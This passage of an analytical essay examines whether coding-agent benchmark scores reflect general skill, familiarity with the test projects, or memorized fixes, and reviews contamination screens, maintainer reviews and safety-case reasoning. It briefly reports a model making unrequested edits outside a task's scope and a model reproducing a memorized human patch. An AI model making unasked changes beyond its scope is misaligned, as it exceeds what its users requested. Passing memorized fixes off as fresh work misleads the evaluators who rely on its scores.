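| None | 25.5% ± 2.2 | 41.7% | 61.0% |
| Initial notes | 28.3% ± 1.4 | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined notes | 33.0% ± 1.8 | 56.2% | 58.6% |

The refined notes added 7.5 points, entirely because the agent produced a usable patch more often. The patches were no better. Shepard and Albrecht suggest that the notes mainly help the agent reach the right file. In 31 issues, only the agent with refined notes succeeded consistently. Many of these issues mention a feature that users see, but the fault is in an internal module with a different name. Nine of the 31 were from Django, fewer than the 14 we would expect from its share of the benchmark. The model probably already knew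 Django's predictable layout, so the notes may have had less to add.

But only 30% of the 104 lines that the refinement added to the notes concern the project's particular files, functions or modules. The rest are general working habits, such as reproducing an error before fixing it, and rules about the quality of the output. Some of the project-specific content is also wrong. The Django notes give `django/core/tests/test_checks.py` as an example of a test file, but Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder, and no such file exists.

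Results from a second model cast further doubt on familiarity as the explanation. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size, resolved 28.4% of the issues without notes and 27.0% with refined notes of its own. With the notes written for Qwen, it resolved only 13.2%, because it tended to write about what it would do instead of doing it. Facts about Django should be equally true for both models, so the notes must have affected how the models worked as well as what they knew.

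Other research on such files is also mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) finds that they don't significantly improve agents' performance, even though agents follow the instructions and explore and test more thoroughly. Shepard and Albrecht cite a different study in which the files shortened agents' running time by 28.6%, but that study didn't measure whether the agents' changes were correct.

*Libra* (Zhao, Chiu and Wang, 2026) focuses on navigation alone. Its system adds text files, called catalogs, that describe what each folder and file in a repository contains. One model writes questions about random pieces of the code, another tries to find the file that answers each question, and a third corrects the catalogs after failures. On 300 new questions about sympy, the catalogs raised the share of correctly named files from 60.3% to 81.0%.

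The catalogs also helped on 199 real issues from SWE-bench Lite, an earlier selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks. With five turns, an agent using GPT-5-mini found the right file in 77.8% of cases with the catalogs and 65.8% without them. With ten turns, the figures were 82.3% and 77.0%. Zhao and colleagues measured only localization, so it's unclear how many more issues the agent would have resolved.

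The smaller gain with ten turns suggests that exploration can replace much of this knowledge. GPT-5-mini reached 86% on the sympy questions with 20 turns and no catalogs. Weaker models also gained more from the same catalogs. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 31 points, from 46.0% to 77.0%, while the stronger GPT-5 improved by 12 points, from 77.3% to 89.3%.

Past commits are another possible source of knowledge. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes an agent that can search a project's earlier changes and read the patches and the issues behind them. In Zhao and colleagues' test on the SWE-bench Lite issues, it found the right file in 79.7% of cases, the same as an otherwise similar agent without the commit history. Past commits might still help an agent write a fix once it has found where to make it.

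In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 24 old changes to an internal project without seeing the developers' versions, compared each attempt with what the developers had done, and wrote down the lessons. It then worked on seven later tasks. In the best of four versions of the experiment, the overlap between the files it changed and those the developers had changed was 80% with the lessons and 61% without them, and it took 21% fewer steps with the lessons.

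The lessons added about ten points of overlap on average. Memorized fixes are very unlikely to explain this gain, because the code was internal and the tasks came after the lessons. But seven tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. The agent without lessons had the same information in all four versions, yet its overlap ranged from 61% to 72%. AI judges compared the resulting patches with the developers' patches and narrowly preferred the agent with lessons in most versions. The paper doesn't report how many patches passed tests.

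### Why notes are easier to check

The Django notes mention a test file that doesn't exist, an error a reader can find by checking the notes against the repository. A similar error in SWE-Spot's specialist model would be much harder to find, because the model's knowledge is spread across 4 billion parameters. Researchers can prompt such a model for fixes, as OpenAI did in its audit, but failing to elicit a fix doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it.

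An auditor can search notes for the fixes directly, however long the notes are. If a Django catalog mentioned `edit_only`, for example, the leak would be obvious. Short notes also can't contain many fixes. Shepard and Albrecht used one set of Django notes, based on a single snapshot, for all 231 Django issues, including issues that may be older than the snapshot. That could have leaked some fixes, but only a few, because the notes have only about 13 characters per issue. Libra's catalogs are usually 100 to 1,000 kilobytes and could contain many more.

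Notes also make it easy to test how much a piece of knowledge helps. A researcher can delete one line and run the agent again, or give the same notes to several models. Removing a single fact from a trained model is much harder, and SWE-Spot had to train a new model for each kind of exercise it left out. If the knowledge comes from past commits, the researcher can exclude everything dated after the base commit. Zhao and colleagues' published edits also show how knowledge carries over from one problem to another. After the agent failed two questions about a hyperbolic cosine function in sympy, the editing model added a line to the notes listing the functions in that file, and the agent then succeeded on a question about the ordinary cosine. This fits the transfer criterion's definition of familiarity, because the line helped with a problem it wasn't written for.

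Auditing the notes doesn't reveal what the model already remembers, though. A note that names the right module might prompt the model to recall a fix from training, and Shepard and Albrecht acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Notes for a private repository avoid the problem if none of its code was in the model's training data.

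## What can these scores show about autonomous software engineering?

A company that wants to use an AI agent on its own code usually has only scores from public projects to judge it by. How useful those scores are depends on what the company wants to know about the model.

### Four claims about a model

People use issue-resolution scores to support at least four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What familiarity with the test projects contributes |
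|---|---|---|
| The model can fix issues in well-known public projects | New issues from those projects, with no public fix | Real support |
| The model can fix issues in any project | Issues from many projects, including obscure and private ones | Nothing |
| The model can learn a private codebase as it works | A series of tasks in one private codebase | Nothing |
| Newer models are better engineers than older ones | The same tasks and agent program for every model, with equal exposure to the projects | A distortion, if exposure grows with each model |

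Fix recall supports none of these claims.

The first claim is about $R_1$, the resolution rate without any later history, and the second is about $R_0$, the rate without any knowledge of the projects. The third claim is about improvement. To test it, a researcher would compare how a model does on its twentieth task in a codebase with how it does on the same task when it has never seen the code. SWE-bench can't test this, because the agent starts every task afresh. The experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned from 24 old changes to an internal project had roughly the right design, but only seven test tasks.

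For the fourth claim, let $\Delta$ stand for the newer model's value minus the older model's. Then

$$\Delta R_2 = \Delta R_0 + \Delta(R_1 - R_0) + \Delta(R_2 - R_1).$$

Suppose an older model scores 65%, with 50 points from general skill, 10 from familiarity and 5 from the later history. A newer model has the same general skill but has seen more of the projects, so it gets 15 points from familiarity and 10 from the later history. Its published score is 75%, although it is no better on unfamiliar code.

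The distortion can also hide progress. Suppose one model scores 95% with an $R_0$ of 80%, and its successor scores 96% with an $R_0$ of 90%. The leaderboard shows a gain of one point, but the gain on unfamiliar code is ten points. This matters now that the best models score close to the maximum.

Changes to the agent program can also distort the comparison. When Epoch AI upgraded its program, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher on SWE-bench Verified.

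### Would the maintainers accept the fix?

The hidden tests check whether a patch works, but maintainers may still reject a working patch. In March 2026, METR published a review in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests reject good work. The tests had done so on only one of the 27 issues involved.

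The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

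The unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. This puts an upper limit on copying. If a share $c$ of those patches had been copies of the human fixes, the maintainers should have accepted about 68% of the copies, so overall acceptance would have been at least $0.68c$. Since it was 37%, $c$ can't be much more than 54%. The limit is rough because the 68% comes from only 47 patches, and it doesn't cover fixes that a model remembered but wrote differently. Still, these five models evidently didn't pass mainly by reproducing the human patches.

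Reviewers gave one main reason for each patch they rejected: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Each reason indicates something different about what the model knew.

A patch that doesn't resolve the issue usually suggests that the model misunderstood the problem and that the tests were too weak to catch the mistake. If a patch breaks other code, the model may not have known what depended on the lines it changed, which an experienced maintainer often would. METR's quality category combines general faults, such as long-winded code, with failures to follow the project's own standards, and only the latter suggest that the model didn't know the project's conventions.

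METR's smaller review from August 2025 used finer categories. METR examined 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet by hand, four of which had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours.

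Most of these are failures to follow conventions, and an agent could find many such conventions by looking at neighboring files. In the March review, the agents were working on projects they had almost certainly seen in training. Familiarity with scikit-learn or Sphinx apparently doesn't ensure that a model writes code the way the maintainers want, at least not without instructions to do so. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on ability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get to revise.

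The models in the March review are now old, but newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks from the company Cognition. Project maintainers wrote the tasks, and the grading covers code quality and forbidden approaches as well as hidden tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified but passed 48.8% of the tasks in FrontierCode's main set. The gap partly reflects FrontierCode's harder tasks, so it doesn't measure how many working patches a maintainer would reject.

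A later result separates the two better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score peaked at medium effort and then fell, even though its solutions kept getting more correct. At higher effort, the model occasionally made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighboring file. FrontierCode fails any patch that changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. Instructing the model to be brief reduced the problem, which supports METR's view that some of the gap comes from how people instruct the agent.

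### Work on code that nobody had published

In ordinary work inside a company, a model can almost never recall a memorized fix, because the changes don't exist until somebody makes them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

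Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of this was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average increase at 14% and 18%, though the second result could be due to chance. The researchers think both figures are too low because these methods attribute much of the growth in early 2026 to changes that affected all developers.

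The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests weren't just smaller pieces of the same work. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones didn't rise, which is reassuring but limited evidence of quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. The share of pull requests with any human review also fell from 89% to 68%, which gave people fewer chances to notice mistakes.

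The company's repositories are private, so the models had probably never seen most of the code in training, though they would have known the programming languages and many of the public libraries it uses. The study is therefore better evidence than SWE-bench for the second claim, that models can work on any project, but it covers only one company.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was 12%, which could be chance, but the difference between the two gains was statistically significant. Unfamiliarity with the older code is one possible reason. The company began its core program in 2012, and code that old tends to contain many decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which a model may handle better because it was trained on public code that uses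 it, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

The study provides much less evidence about autonomy. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, but developers were still using the tools and submitting the results under their own names. They could choose suitable tasks, explain the background, reject bad attempts and correct the rest. Pull requests labeled as AI-written merged as often as others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The developers' help probably explains part of the contrast with METR's review.

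The third claim, about learning a private codebase, also remains open. The estimated gain grew from 1.51 times after three months with the tools to 1.99 times after nine, as we might expect if the AI were learning the company's code. But the developers were also learning to use the tools, and better models came out during the same period. The researchers also tested for a release effect in August 2025, when no model came out, and found one as large as those of the real releases. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience.

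An account from Anthropic is closer to the evidence needed for the third claim, though it is only an anecdote from the model's developer. Engineers in London had to set up a model in an unfamiliar internal production environment. Claude Mythos Preview fixed one error after another by examining other environments, reading the documentation and following clues in earlier commits. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview often mistook correlation for cause, so it still couldn't be left to handle production problems alone.

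### A remembered fix doesn't mean a missing skill

A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task without it, so evidence of contamination doesn't show that models can't do the work. Suppose a model scores 95% and used a memory of the fix on 30% of the tasks. Its score without those memories could be anywhere from 65%, if it needed all of them, to 95%, if it needed none.

Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it. At the end, the model seemed to recall the gold patch, the human-written fix, and reproduced its exact helper functions. Someone who compared only the two patches would see strong evidence of memorization, but would not see that the model had already solved the problem.

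Results on newly written tasks also show substantial ability. Fable 5.1 averaged 67.4% on DeepSWE, whose solutions the projects never merged. Anthropic considers this score slightly too low because the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long tasks from the company Proximal, Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. One task is to rewrite a large scientific program in another language, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task. These tests are better evidence of autonomy than the company study because agents work through them alone. They still use public software, so a model may know the starting code well.

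### How developers screen for memorized fixes

Some developers now check for memorized fixes before they publish scores. Anthropic described its method in the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's test results and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The check covers SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages.

Anthropic tries to remove the benchmarks from the training data. After the test, a Claude model compares every patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized the fix. Signs of memorization include identical code where other solutions were possible and unusual comments that match the original. The grader is instructed to ignore any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler rule flags patches that copy a lot of comment text.

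Anthropic drops a task for all the models in the comparison if either check flags any attempt by any of them, then recalculates the scores. It repeats this for the whole range of cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.7, the screen removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points. Before screening, the lead was 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Most of the lead remains on all three, and Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

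A small change in the total can hide a large difference on the flagged tasks. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the screen removes, and let $d$ be the number of points by which the lead shrinks. Then

$$\text{lead on flagged tasks} - \text{lead on the others} = \frac{d}{f}.$$

On the benchmark where the lead shrank most, $d$ is 3.5 points and $f$ is between 8% and 15%, so the lead must have been 23 to 44 points larger on the flagged tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some harder problems that the older models couldn't solve.

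Removing the flagged tasks should shrink Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 even if none of the flagged patches were copied. A patch that looks like a copy of the gold patch will almost always pass, so the tasks flagged because of Mythos Preview's attempts are mostly tasks that it passed. There is no similar reason to expect that Opus 4.6 passed them. Since the lead shrank so little, Anthropic's result is decent evidence that copied patches don't account for the lead.

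The same selection also distorts a single model's score when someone uses a screen to correct it. Models can often match the gold patch on short, obvious fixes without recalling it, and these fixes are also easy to get right. A model with no memory of any fix might resolve 98% of 100 tasks with very short fixes and 75% of the other 400, for a total of 79.6%. If the screen wrongly flags 50 of the short fixes, the score on the remaining tasks is 77.6%. Someone could then wrongly attribute the two-point drop to memorization.

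The instruction to ignore inevitable similarity should reduce this problem, but it relies on another model's judgment of what is inevitable. A better check would be to run the screen on issues where recall is impossible, such as those newer than the training data, with fixes of similar length. If it flagged 10% of SWE-bench Verified and 6% of the new issues, most of its flags on SWE-bench Verified would probably be false.

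The screen compares patches, so it can also miss fixes that a model remembers but writes differently. It isn't designed to detect familiarity with a repository. It can show that copied patches don't explain most of one model's lead over another, but not how well either model would do on unfamiliar code.

Developers have published less about these screens since then. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without the flagged tasks. *SWE Atlas* describes those tasks as excluded from the headline scores. But according to ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the headline score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro includes them, and Anthropic didn't identify them.

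The flagged tasks make it harder to compare models from different companies. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, a difference of about 42 of the 731 tasks. If the screen flagged 8% of the benchmark, as the lower end of the range for Mythos Preview would suggest, it flagged about 58 tasks. Those tasks could account for all of Opus 4.7's lead or none of it, and outsiders can't tell which without a list of them.

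In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. It referred readers to the April card for the screening method and gave no new filtered scores. The September card for Fable 5.1 drops SWE-bench Verified but still lists SWE-bench Pro, at 81.2%, without mentioning a screen. OpenAI instead audited the benchmarks and withdrew its recommendation of both.

### What a report should include

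A few additions would make published scores much easier to interpret, and developers already have most of the data.

Separate results for each project are more informative than a total, which can hide weak results elsewhere because Django supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. In METR's review, the gap between the automated score and maintainer acceptance narrowed by about 12 points a year in scikit-learn but widened by about 21 in Sphinx. The scikit-learn trend could be chance, but the average of the two would describe neither project. Results by project also need error margins. For a model that resolves 90% of the 44 Sphinx tasks in Verified, the margin is about 9 points in either direction.

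Developers should also report separate scores for fixes published before and after the training cutoff, and say so if no tasks fall after it. Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, and the original SWE-bench Pro tasks had been public since September 2025, so all of those fixes could have been in its training data. Anthropic gives this kind of warning elsewhere in the same system card, where it says that training data may overlap with a mathematics benchmark that uses problems from June 2026 and that it can't rule out contamination.

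Published results should include scores with and without the flagged tasks, the IDs of those tasks, and how often the screen wrongly flags issues the model can't have seen. The IDs would let other people check the flags and exclude the same tasks when scoring a competitor's model. Publishing only the score without flagged tasks would be worse, because the screen removes easy tasks as well as memorized ones.

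The last addition is how much exploration each result took, since a model may search longer when the code is unfamiliar, even if its score barely changes. Anthropic already plots scores against dollar cost per task for several benchmarks. On one of them, Fable 5.1 at medium effort costs $3.53 per task. Dollar costs are useful to buyers, but they depend on prices and on how much text the model writes while reasoning. The number of searches and files opened before the first edit would better indicate familiarity, especially if reported separately for famous and private projects.

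These additions would help most with the first and fourth claims. To support the second, a developer would also need to test the model on private or obscure repositories. For the third, the agent would have to keep what it learned from one task to the next, which a standard issue-resolution benchmark doesn't allow.

### When scores inform safety decisions

In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI states that accurate measurements of capability matter for its decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

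In a safety case, whether it is more dangerous to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability depends on the argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out long engineering projects alone, and therefore couldn't speed up AI research or build harmful software without expert help. If the score is too low, the developer might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Broken tests could cause such an underestimate, and so could an analyst who sees signs of contamination and subtracts every flagged task from the score as if the model could solve none of them.

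If a score is used to argue that a model is reliable enough to maintain security software with little supervision, an overestimate is dangerous. Fix recall produces such an overestimate, because the model would look dependable on old bugs in famous projects and then fail on new ones in the company's own code. An inflated score could also lead a developer to restrict a model more than necessary, which disadvantages users but is a safer mistake.

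The two arguments therefore require opposite assumptions about the same uncertain score. If 15% of a benchmark's tasks show signs of recall and the model passed all of them, someone arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous should assume it could have solved those tasks without recall, while someone arguing that it is dependable should assume it couldn't have.
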